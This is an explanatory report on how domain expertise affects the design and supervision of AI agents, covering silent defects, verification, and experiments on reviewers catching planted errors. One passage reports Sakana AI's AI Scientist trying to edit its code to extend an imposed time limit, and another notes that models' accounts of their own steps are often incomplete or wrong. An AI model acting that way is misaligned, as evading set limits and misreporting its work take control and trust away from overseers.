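# Domain expertise in the design and supervision of AI agents

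## Agents, the fields they work in, and the people who design and supervise them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person, plans steps towards it and carries them out with tools such as files, program code and the web. For example, an agent can open a spreadsheet, write and run a script to analyse it, fix any errors and return a finished table, whereas a chatbot can answer a question about the spreadsheet. People now use agents to write software, analyse laboratory data and draft professional documents, work that used to require training in the field. The person who sets the task may have all, some or none of that training, and it is not obvious how much this matters.

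Domain expertise is working knowledge of the field a task belongs to, meaning its facts, its accepted methods and what a plausible result looks like.

### From a goal to a finished result

An agent has two main parts. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, interprets the goal and breaks it into steps. An action layer, software that connects the model to tools, memory and outside services, executes those steps. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe this sequence as goal, plan and execution, and point out that errors can occur at each transition. The model may misread what the person wanted when it turns the goal into a plan. The agent may then depart from the plan, because it revises its steps whenever it encounters a missing file, an odd data format or an error message.

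Passi and Singh observed this in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fruit flies moved with an LED on and off, using speeds that tracking software had taken from video. The agent was expected to average each fly's speed under each condition, then average across the flies. The goal was sound, but in one run the agent went about it incorrectly, skipping the fly-by-fly step and using a single fly to represent the whole group.

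A user who hands over a task like this delegates judgment as well as labour. Passi and Singh distinguish delegating action from delegating discretion, the judgment about what procedure to follow. Whereas someone who types an averaging formula into a spreadsheet has already chosen the method, someone who asks an agent whether flies move more in the light leaves the method open unless they specify it. They can only do that if they know what the method should be.

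### Where a person can step in

A person can steer an agent before it runs through configuration and guidance. Configuration sets boundaries, such as which folders the agent may open, how much computing time it may use, and which actions need approval. Guidance includes supplying background, reviewing the proposed plan, or doing part of the task by hand first. Agents do not always stay within their boundaries. In 2024, the company Sakana AI tested the AI Scientist, a system for automating research, and set a time limit on its experiments. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

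During the run, a person can watch the agent's actions, approve intermediate results and stop the work, but the agent moves on to the next step while the person is still making sense of the last one. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four exchanges between user and agent. The agent took around ten actions per instruction on average, and occasionally more than a hundred. A user who reads only the agent's output at the end of each exchange therefore looks at the work about four times in a typical session, however many actions the agent takes.

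After the run, a person can audit the agent's work by checking the result, reconstructing how the agent reached it, and running the task again if necessary. Checking the result is the easier part. Passi and Singh cite a study in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two cities among the birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The answer is two city names, but the agents exchanged 90 messages to produce it, and the log ran to 7,230 words, which would take roughly half an hour to read.

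### Designers and supervising users

A designer is anyone who shapes an agent before use by writing its instructions, choosing its tools or building the tests used to evaluate it. The term covers engineers at an AI company as well as an insurance firm employee who writes the standing instructions for an agent her colleagues will use. Designers decide what an agent can access, when it must ask permission, which methods its instructions prescribe and what counts as a correct result. These choices affect every later run. In the fly laboratory, for instance, somebody had to decide how much a figure could differ from the reference answer and still pass.

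A supervising user is the person who sets each of an agent's tasks, checks the work and decides whether to accept it. To see how users and agents divide decisions, Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

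The fly experiment suggests that the technical decisions people seem to delegate are not always separate from the ones they seem to keep, which need knowledge of the field. Using one fly to represent the group looks like a detail of execution, but it was also a bad scientific judgment.

The same person can fill both roles, as when a biologist writes an agent's instructions and later reviews its output, or they can be filled by people who never meet. Passi and Singh place a third party between the two roles, the deployer, which is the organisation that decides where to use agents in its work and how much time and authority its staff get for checking them.

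Much of the close-up research on supervision looks at software developers supervising agents that do software work. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), an observational study, admitted only people with at least three years of professional development experience or of graduate research in a software-heavy field, so that they could judge an agent's output critically. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), researchers interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own large technology company, and nearly all used agents several times a week. These are good samples for learning how skilled supervision works, but we can learn little from them about people who supervise work outside their expertise, such as an accountant checking a script, because all the participants were working in their own field.

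### Domain expertise, coding proficiency, experience with AI tools and job title

The accountant in Anthropic's report has never used Python, a common programming language, and wants a script that reconciles accounts, or checks that two sets of records agree. They can state exactly which rules the script has to enforce, and they notice when it mishandles an unusual case at the month-end close. Anthropic reasonably counts them as an expert at that task. Suppose a payment leaves the company's books on 31 March and reaches the bank on 2 April. Whether the script should flag the mismatch is an accounting question that someone can't answer just by being good at reading code.

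She lacks coding proficiency, the ability to read, write and test program code. Coding proficiency is domain expertise only when the task itself is programming. A programmer who knows no accounting could confirm that the same script applies the rule about late payments correctly, without knowing whether the rule is right. The programmer might also notice a problem the accountant would miss, such as the script skipping every row with a badly formatted date. This kind of task belongs to two fields, and someone skilled in one can be unable to judge the other.

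Experience with AI tools is different from domain expertise. A person who delegates to agents every day learns how to phrase a request and when to give up and start over, but may not check the work any better. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment in which 36 participants supervised an agent, those who rated their own Python skills higher tended to oversee it more effectively. Self-reported experience with agent tools had no detectable association with whether participants resolved the defects. The experiment was small and relied on self-ratings, but it is reason enough not to assume that a frequent user is a competent checker.

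Job title is the easiest of the four to look up, but it is a poor guide to the other three. Anthropic gives the example of a lawyer who builds a script to flag missing clauses across a folder of contracts. It classifies that session under legal occupations, even though the work is mostly software. A title can also overstate what someone knows. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner in it. Anthropic therefore rated expertise task by task, based on how users conducted their sessions, and found that sessions with higher ratings succeeded more often.

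### Silent defects and visible failures

Errors in an agent's work differ in how much they demand of the person checking it.

A visible failure is an error that produces an obvious sign, such as a crash or a failed test. The accountant's script stops halfway and prints a message that a column is missing from the ledger file. She can tell that the reconciliation is unfinished, even if she has no idea how to fix the script.

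A silent defect is an error that triggers no warning and passes the checks in place. For example, Python numbers the items in a list from zero, while MATLAB, a program common in laboratories, numbers them from one. If an agent moves fly data between the two without adjusting for this, every label will be one video frame away from the movement it describes, but the code will run without errors and the plot will look reasonable.

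The run with the single fly also had a silent defect. That fly happened to move at nearly the group's average speed, so the final figures fell within the laboratory's tolerance and the run passed.

Whether a defect is silent depends on the checks as well as on the error. If a designer adds a test that compares the labels with a few hand-marked frames, the numbering mistake makes the test fail and is no longer silent. But somebody has to know that the mistake is likely before they can write that test. Distinguishing silent defects from visible ones is also useful in experiments, because a supervisor who deals well with crashes may be bad at finding silent errors. Each participant in *Looks Fine to Me* received two tasks with a silent defect, two with a blatant one and two with none.

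### What agents can do in December 2026

This matters because agents can now handle jobs much too large for a user to redo by hand. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a common measure of this ability. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, or estimates their times, and then calculates the task length at which a given agent succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs, which is usually several times shorter.

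In March 2026 Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. By May METR was warning that its tasks had become too easy to give dependable measurements above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented a harder set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update put the best recent models at tasks that take a person about a working week, with the length doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI similarly reported that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks in-house that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people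 still chose the priorities and judged the results.

METR's time horizons are based on well-defined tasks, which are mostly about software, are self-contained, and have success criteria that a computer can check. The human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project. Agents do worse where success is a matter of judgment. Faisal reports that METR also asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and that its staff found none of them good enough to use. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the institute's standard for an employee, not even the two strongest on Epoch's own capability index. Results also vary within a single field. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents completed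 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at checking on the training of new models but failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks related to running finished ones.

A supervising user may receive several days' worth of work from someone else's profession all at once, and that work may be useful but still need to be read before it is accepted. This is happening outside software too. In Anthropic's records, writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20% of Claude Code sessions in seven months, and the fastest-growing groups of users outside software were in management, sales and law. Many of these users can now commission work that they could not have done themselves.

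Do the people who design or supervise agents need to know the field the agents work in? How does their knowledge affect the errors they find, especially silent defects? If neither the designer nor the user has that knowledge, does it come from a colleague, a hired specialist, a written procedure, or another AI model?

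## Why checking an agent's work takes knowledge of the field

To correct a silent defect, a reviewer has to suspect that something may be wrong, choose a check that could reveal it, interpret the result correctly and then repair the fault. A crash or a failed test gives the reviewer a reason to suspect a problem. When the output looks clean, the reviewer has to suspect one without that prompt, which mostly depends on knowing how results in that field tend to go wrong.

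### From suspicion to repair

One task in the fly laboratory was to label each moment of a leg's movement as stance, when the leg is on the ground, or swing, when it is moving through the air. The analysis labels a moment as swing if the leg's speed is above a cutoff, and as stance if it is below. Passi and Singh describe how the lead researcher, whom they call Ryo, checks this kind of analysis. Ryo knows that the labels only make sense while the fly is walking. A grooming fly also moves its legs, and calling that movement a swing would be misleading. Someone who has never worked with flies would have no reason to look for grooming in the data.

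Ryo checks the analysis by plotting the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Looking at the plot takes seconds, but thinking of drawing it requires some knowledge of how flies walk. The plot would not reveal the one-frame shift between Python and MATLAB, and suspecting that error requires coding proficiency more than knowledge of biology.

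Reading the result also takes skill. The raw speed signal is jagged, so the analysis has to smooth it before applying the cutoff. Otherwise, noise will make the labels flicker between stance and swing. A reviewer who doesn't know this could mistake the flicker for quick steps, or the raw signal's normal jaggedness for a fault.

The reviewer can often ask the agent to fix the error, but has to tell it the right method and recognise whether it has used that method. The single-fly run already gave nearly the right figures, so a reviewer who asked for a correction and checked only the new figures could not have told whether the method had changed.

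A reviewer who fails to suspect a problem, choose the right check or read the result correctly will miss the defect. To use invented numbers, a reviewer who succeeds at each of these steps 80% of the time will catch 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of silent defects. If the same reviewer suspects a problem only 30% of the time, the figure falls to about 19%. Someone who could carry out any check an expert suggested might therefore still catch few defects when working alone.

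### How many defects get through

A simple formula connects the reviewer's skill to the errors that reach the final work:

errors that remain = silent defects × (1 − catch rate)

The catch rate is the share of errors that a reviewer finds. Researchers can measure it by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. The formula assumes that the reviewer repairs every error they catch. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent completes 1,000 tasks, 40 of which contain a silent defect, and that a better agent later halves that number.

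| Silent defects in 1,000 tasks | Left by a reviewer who catches 20% | Left by a reviewer who catches 60% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 20 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

With the better agent, the weaker reviewer still lets through twice as many defects as the stronger one, but the difference is 8 defects instead of 16. An organisation deciding whether to pay for an expert reviewer should look at the difference. If each remaining defect costs $500, the stronger reviewer saves $8,000 per thousand tasks with the old agent and $4,000 with the new one. If agents keep improving, at some point the saving won't cover the expert's pay. But organisations may respond to better agents by giving them more work. If the new agent does 2,000 tasks instead of 1,000, there are 40 defects again and the expert saves as much as before.

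Judging a reviewer requires counting false alarms, meaning correct work marked as wrong, as well as catches, because anyone can catch every defect by rejecting everything. In the first row of the table, 960 tasks are correct. If the stronger reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of them, that makes 48 false alarms alongside 24 defects caught, so two out of three rejections are mistaken. With the better agent, there are 49 false alarms and only 12 defects caught, so about four out of five rejections are mistaken. Each false alarm takes somebody's time, and people may start to ignore a reviewer whose rejections are usually wrong. Knowledge of the field should help reduce false alarms too, since it includes knowing which odd-looking results are normal.

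### Reviewers may relax as agents improve

The reviewer's catch rate, assumed constant so far, may fall as the agent improves. Bainbridge (1983) gave reasons to expect this in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on automated industrial plants. Operators do not monitor a machine effectively once it has been working acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log is a common remedy, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Suppose the agent's defects fall from 40 to 20, and the reviewer, who used to catch 60% of them, relaxes and catches 20%. Then 16 defects get through, as many as before the agent improved.

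Knowledge also fades without practice. Bainbridge pointed out that people recall what they use often, and that operators come to understand a process only by using what they know and seeing the results. The automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, a background later operators would lack. The same could happen in an accounts department. Someone who reconciled ledgers by hand for ten years knows where they go wrong, but a new hire who has only approved an agent's reconciliations may never learn. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

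The comparison with industrial plants is imperfect. Bainbridge drew partly on research showing that people cannot watch for a rare event on a quiet display for more than about half an hour, but someone reviewing a finished document can read at their own pace and take breaks. Passi and Singh still expect complacency with agents, and argue that it can make a highly reliable agent harder to oversee than an unreliable one. Only measurement can settle how large the effect is with agents.

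Bainbridge also recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is out of control. An agent designed this way would stop when a file is missing instead of quietly working around it. Some silent defects would then become visible failures, and catching them would depend less on the reviewer being suspicious.

### Judging the agent instead of the work

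People who can't judge a piece of work can sometimes judge whoever did it, as most of us do with doctors and mechanics. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes assessing an issue yourself from assessing how reliable the people testifying about it are. In the philosophy paper *Experts*, Goldman (2001) explored the second approach. He imagined a novice facing two experts who disagree, with no opinions about the subject that would help the novice choose between them. The novice can still look at five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. How useful is this evidence to someone supervising an agent in an unfamiliar field?

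An expert's arguments are of limited use to a novice, because much of what an expert says is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice can't tell whether it is true. The novice may still notice that one expert answers every objection while another doesn't. But Goldman warned against reading much into a quick, smooth delivery, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses have that too. Smooth delivery is even weaker evidence in a language model, which can write fluently about a wrong answer. Asking the agent to explain itself doesn't solve this. Passi and Singh note that a model's account of its own steps is often incomplete or wrong.

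Agreement between experts can mislead as well. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes: a hundred of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. In terms of probability, a second opinion adds something only if

P(second agrees | first is right) > P(second agrees | first is wrong)

The easiest way to get a second opinion on an agent's work is to run the task again. Suppose the second run repeats a correct answer 90% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. Agreement then triples the odds that the answer is right. But if the model tends to misunderstand this kind of task in the same way every time, it may repeat the wrong answer 90% of the time too, and agreement is then no evidence that the answer is right. Rerunning is therefore a decent test for random slips but a poor one for consistent misunderstandings, and a novice will struggle to know which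 kind of error to expect. *When experts disagree* (2006) disputes Goldman's general principle and the assumption behind his proof, but agrees that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea.

An agent's nearest equivalent to a credential is its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Patients can expect a doctor with a medical degree to handle cases that were not on the exam, because examiners have checked that the doctor has mastered the methods of the field. A benchmark score is weaker evidence of competence on other tasks because agents' abilities are more uneven, as the results of OpenAI's agents within AI research show.

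To show that interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of studies of cancer drugs. Only 5% of the studies sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits. Companies that sell AI agents also publish much of the evidence about how well those agents work, and a novice should take that into account.

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone can see whether the prediction comes true. A homeowner who can't diagnose an air conditioner can still tell that it works again after the repair. Users can build up the same kind of evidence about an agent, as long as a layperson can eventually recognize its successes and failures. But silent defects often stay hidden, and a novice who never discovers the 40 defects in 1,000 tasks will remember a perfect record.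 The record also covers only one version of the agent, which the company may replace within months.

### How much knowledge is enough

A supervisor may not need to be able to do the work. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently about that work with the people who do it. They argue that someone can acquire interactional expertise by talking with specialists for long enough, without practising the field, and can then make technical judgments as good as a practitioner's. They also argue that peer review depends on interactional expertise and that it is a main resource for managers of technical projects.

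Collins, a sociologist, spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already brought noise down to the required level, so the extra length would give the detectors the sensitivity they needed. This sounds decisive to an outsider, but Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the large detectors would need in order to get enough light. It had not. Barish agreed that power recycling could add new noise, but he considered that a routine engineering problem.

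Although Collins couldn't build a detector himself, he had found a gap in the argument and a question that exposed it, which is most of what a reviewer needs to do. But he was drawing partly on the doubts of a physicist inside the project.

If the argument holds for agents, a laboratory manager or a specialist editor might supervise them well without being able to do the analysis. It is less encouraging for someone who hopes to learn a field quickly. Collins had spent nearly a decade in the field by the time he could pass as a gravitational-wave physicist in a test of written answers, and the test left out mathematical questions. Collins and Evans also warn that a clear explanation can make readers feel they understand a science when they don't. Users of agents should be especially wary of this false sense of understanding, because agents can produce a clear explanation of almost any method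 on request.

*Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on the pair's earlier book, lists some lower levels of knowledge. "Beer-mat knowledge" is the kind that fits on a coaster. Knowing how a bishop moves, for example, doesn't make someone a chess player. Someone who reads the technical literature knows more, but may not know which parts of it matter to the field. A conscientious user who reads up before checking an agent's work is probably at this level.

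Interactional expertise, which Collins and Evans define by what a person can say, may also be insufficient for some reviews. A reviewer may be able to spot an implausible number in a table of thousands only after producing many such tables. A reviewer with only interactional expertise would also depend on the agent or a colleague for difficult repairs.

Expertise in a neighbouring field could even be a handicap. In *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, Mars (2026) argues that experts do worse than novices on problems that look like their own but have different causes, because the familiar vocabulary makes them too confident to check whether their usual methods apply. An accountant who knows one country's tax rules might approve a return for another country without looking up the rules, as a beginner would have done. The mechanism is plausible, but Mars presents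 no new data, and the claim that experts "reliably" do worse is stronger than the studies cited in the paper support. The argument is a good reason to check that a reviewer knows the relevant kind of accounting, but it does little to justify choosing a reviewer who knows no accounting at all.

### When checking is easier than doing the work

A serious objection is that people often check things they don't understand. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay about which tasks AI can learn, gives the example of a website like Instagram. A team of engineers needs years to write the code, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. A sudoku also takes far longer to solve than to check.

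*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) has an even clearer example, the task of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking an answer takes one multiplication. The checker does not have to trust the solver or know anything about the solver's method. An unreliable AI system is fine for tasks like this, because rejecting a wrong answer takes almost no work.

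Much ordinary work can be checked fairly easily. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) mentions running code, clicking a link to see whether the page exists, and giving a mathematical proof to a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs. People can also make checking easier in advance. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out that marking a competition problem is trivial with an answer key, and that good tests save reviewers from reading code line by line. One expert can write the key or the tests, and thousands of people without that expertise can use them.

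This argument is strong, and it is right for some tasks, but somebody has to decide whether the check measures the right thing. Nobody has to decide that for the primes, because a correct answer is defined as one that gives back the original number. A layperson testing the website can confirm that photos load and comments appear, but not that the site stores passwords safely. A working link proves that a page exists, but the page may contradict the claim it is cited to support.

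The single-fly run passed the fly laboratory's prepared check because the check compared only final figures, whereas the scientists also cared about the method. They found the problem by reading through what the agent had done, and they needed their knowledge of the field to recognise it.

A check that is easy to run moves much of the need for expertise from the person who runs it to the person who writes it. This saves expert time when an organisation has thousands of similar tasks, because the expert only has to design the check once. It saves much less on a one-off task, where designing a good check could take as long as reviewing the work. Sometimes the user is the only relevant authority. For example, a user doesn't need training in design to say whether a poster has the colours they asked for.

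*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* also gives examples of work that is no easier to check than to do. Following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one, and checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. People increasingly give data analysis and writing to agents, so these exceptions cover a lot of agents' work.

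### What a knowledgeable supervisor still needs

Knowing the field is no help to a reviewer who can't see what the agent did or has no power to change it. Passi and Singh set out four conditions for effective oversight:

- Knowledge: the user understands what the agent can do, where its limits are and how it tends to fail.
- Observation: the user can see and interpret the agent's intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its final output.
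- Control: the user can direct the work and set limits on it.
- Intervention: the user can pause, redirect or undo the work before errors build up.

Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh found that companies building agents nevertheless focus on intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

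This list mainly covers knowledge of the agent rather than domain expertise. Passi and Singh say that anticipating failures requires understanding the task and its standards of practice as well as the agent. They advise organisations to work out what domain expertise a review needs, and to give reviewers the time and authority to use it. An accountant who sees only the final totals can't find the payment with the wrong date, and if she has no authority to delay the month-end close, finding it may not change anything.

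## Experiments on what reviewers know and which defects they find

Most controlled experiments on this question use programming tasks, so coding proficiency counts as domain expertise in them. Researchers choose these tasks because they can plant an error in a short program and then establish conclusively whether a participant removed it, which is much harder with a legal memo or a tax opinion. However, the results may not carry over to other fields.

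### Planting silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, researchers at the National University of Singapore and the MIT Media Lab gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. The tasks were ones a gym's software might need, such as totalling members' bills or building class registers. For each task, participants told a coding agent to write a function, and the agent put its code straight into the file. Participants could then read the code, try it on made-up inputs, question the agent or edit the code by hand. The code had to pass some automatic checks before they could hand it in, and the researchers warned them in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

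The researchers chose in advance which defect, if any, the agent's first attempt would contain. Code with a blatant defect, such as a function that returned an empty list, failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. Code with a silent defect passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements.

The six people who rated themselves beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of the silent defects they faced, the 23 intermediate programmers fixed 39.1%, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57.1%. Experience with agents made no detectable difference.

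The result is in the expected direction, but its size is very uncertain. Beginners made two fixes out of a possible 12, and advanced programmers made eight out of 14. Two more fixes would have doubled the beginners' rate. Fix rates also varied more between defects than between skill groups. Participants fixed nine out of 12 in the billing task but only one out of 12 in a scheduling task, where the agent's code merged back-to-back classes into a single booking. Each person had two silent defects to find, so a beginner's score could depend as much on which tasks they were given as on what they knew.

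Even the beginners could write simple scripts. The experiment therefore compared people who knew some Python with people who knew a lot, and its results don't show how an accountant who has never programmed would have done.

### Where the checks went wrong

The researchers also recorded what each participant did, which helps explain how the defects passed review. In the billing task, the agent had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The faulty code ignored refunds as well. If a member paid $50 and later got a full refund, the code would give a balance of $50 instead of zero.

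Rerunning the example from the task description would not necessarily reveal this mistake, nor would asking the agent to check its own work. Even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would pass. The participant had to think of testing a refund or notice the mistake while reading the code.

One of the 72 silent-defect tasks had no usable result. The researchers traced the other 71 through the steps of detection:

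| What the participant did | Tasks | Share of the tasks in the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | |
| Checked something beyond the required automatic checks | 65 | 92% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 62% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Understood what the evidence meant | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed the defect | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, which makes 28 out of 71, or 39%.

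Almost everyone did some checking, so the misses were not mainly due to laziness. Participants most often went wrong in deciding what to check. In 23 tasks they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its code. Once they tested a task-specific risk, they got through each later step nearly nine times out of ten. One participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored letter case, tried it, and found that the code failed.

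This fits the argument that suspecting the right problem is the hardest part of reviewing. But the researchers had to judge by hand whether a check was relevant, and a second person who coded a sample of the data agreed with the first only 75% of the time. The researchers also didn't break the steps down by skill, so advanced programmers may have done better because they suspected the right problems or because they were better at reading code.

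Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing what they had found, so these averages alone are not enough to conclude that reviewers should slow down.

Practice may have helped a lot. Participants did the six tasks in two rounds of three, and saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the second round. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, an improvement about as large as the gap between beginners and intermediate programmers. More of their checks were relevant in the second round, though they didn't check more often. One participant, who had been sure that all three of the first solutions were right, began to suspect traps after learning that one had failed. Users of agents rarely get this kind of feedback about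 which silent defects they missed.

### Confidence and the effect of a visible failure

Participants usually did not know when they had missed something. After each task they rated how confident they were that the code met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they had left a silent defect in place, they gave a rating of four or five out of five. Seeing their results after the first round did not make their confidence noticeably more accurate in the second. The less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. An organisation therefore can't rely on asking reviewers how sure they are to find out whether they know enough to review the code.

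A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task whose checks had failed, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. This suggests that a single success may be enough to make a reviewer relax, but those 11 tasks came from only six people, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

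Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found the same misplaced confidence but no benefit from skill. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions with AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a function's result. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident either way. Neither programming experience nor Python expertise predicted who would be right.

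The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Most of the programmers Kaufman and colleagues recruited had at least moderate Python skills, so the study had few weak programmers to compare with the strong ones. The assertions were also small logic puzzles, and participants could see the function and its description. Experience may help less with such puzzles than with working out what could go wrong in a billing system. Still, their result is a good reason not to treat the percentages from *Looks Fine to Me* as a general rule about skill.

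### Security flaws

Security flaws are usually silent defects, since an insecure login page works until somebody attacks it. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested coding agents on realistic tasks and found that more than 70% of the working code contained flaws an attacker could exploit. Agents have improved a lot in the year since, so the current figure may well be different.

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that comes closest to measuring how many of these flaws novices and experts would let through. The researchers hired 159 developers, mostly freelancers, to build part of a website where users could register, log in and save a list of links. A third worked without AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. The researchers scored each working submission from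 zero to five according to how many common security problems it avoided.

Developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. The effect was modest, and the paper reports its size inconsistently. About five extra years of experience raised the odds of avoiding a flaw by 43% according to the text, but by 23% according to the results table. Self-reported security experience did not help. Participants with some averaged a score of 1.95 and those with none averaged 2.20, a difference that could easily be chance. "Security experience" could mean anything from a single course to a job at a security company, so this result may reflect the broad measure more than the ability of security experts.

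Average scores were a little higher with Gemini than without it, but Jost and colleagues could not rule out chance there either. About 40% of the developers without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 19% of those who used Gemini. But between 93% and 96% of submissions in every group were open to cross-site request forgery, an attack in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send requests the user never intended. The researchers had asked everyone to pay attention to security, but evidently that was not specific enough. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of professional software engineers, concludes that AI assistants leave security measures out unless someone explicitly asks for them. If so, users need to know about this kind of attack before they can ask for protection against it.

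In this trial, experience was associated with safer code, but the effect was measured across all three groups together, including the one without AI, so it doesn't show that experienced people are better at reviewing what an AI system wrote. Some older evidence on reviewing itself comes from an experiment by Perry and colleagues with 47 students and professionals, described by Jost and colleagues. People with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and those with security experience were less likely to trust the assistant's output and copy it. The assistant was an early model, far weaker than today's agents.

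Reviewers may also judge code by things that have little to do with its safety. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between pairs of AI-written fixes for real security flaws. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the two, and some switched to the supposedly human one. So a label can change a reviewer's mind even when the code stays the same, though the experiment measured which fix people preferred, not whether they could spot a bad one.

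### What finished work can hide

People who accept an agent's code often have to explain, extend or repair it later. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such people understand the code. Fifty-four computer science students at two US colleges first took a 12-question quiz on web programming. Each student then had 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, in which players place two symbols per turn.

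Half of the students had an agent that edited their code directly. The other half had a chatbot that had no access to their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt most of the program themselves. The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements.

The students then answered 12 questions about their own programs, of which they could see only the snippets in the questions. They had not known beforehand that they would be questioned.

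| Type of question | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is in your code? | 59% | 96% |
| Which of these names and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

The gap in the first row is the largest but the least worrying, because people naturally recognise what they typed themselves and a reviewer can always look at the code again. The third row matters more, because someone who doesn't know what a function is for will struggle to tell whether it is right. The last row is probably closest to what a reviewer does, and the two groups did equally well on it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that those questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understand how their website behaves even if they don't know the code.

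Among the students who used the chatbot, those who scored higher on the quiz on what they already knew built better games. In the agent group, nearly everyone built a good game, and quiz scores did not predict which games were better. But in both groups, students with higher quiz scores understood their programs better. A teacher or manager who looked only at the agent group's games could not have told which students understood their programs.

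In a final task, the students had 20 minutes to add features to their games, such as a reset button and a new way to win. This time, everyone had only the chatbot. The two groups did about equally well, and Balepur and colleagues argue that this was because two effects cancelled out. They estimate that the agent group gained about 18 percentage points from starting with better code and lost about 20 from understanding it less. These estimates come from a statistical model rather than a separate experiment, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

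An earlier experiment supports the idea that AI-assisted code is not in itself harder for other developers to extend. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) had developers add a feature to a web application, some with AI assistants and some without. Other developers then extended the resulting code without AI. Of the 151 participants, 95% were professionals. The second group worked about as quickly on the AI-assisted code as on the rest, and produced code of similar quality. The tools dated from late 2024, before agents were common. Using AI seems to reduce understanding for the person who would otherwise have written the code, but not for a colleague who inherits it, who has to learn it from scratch either way.

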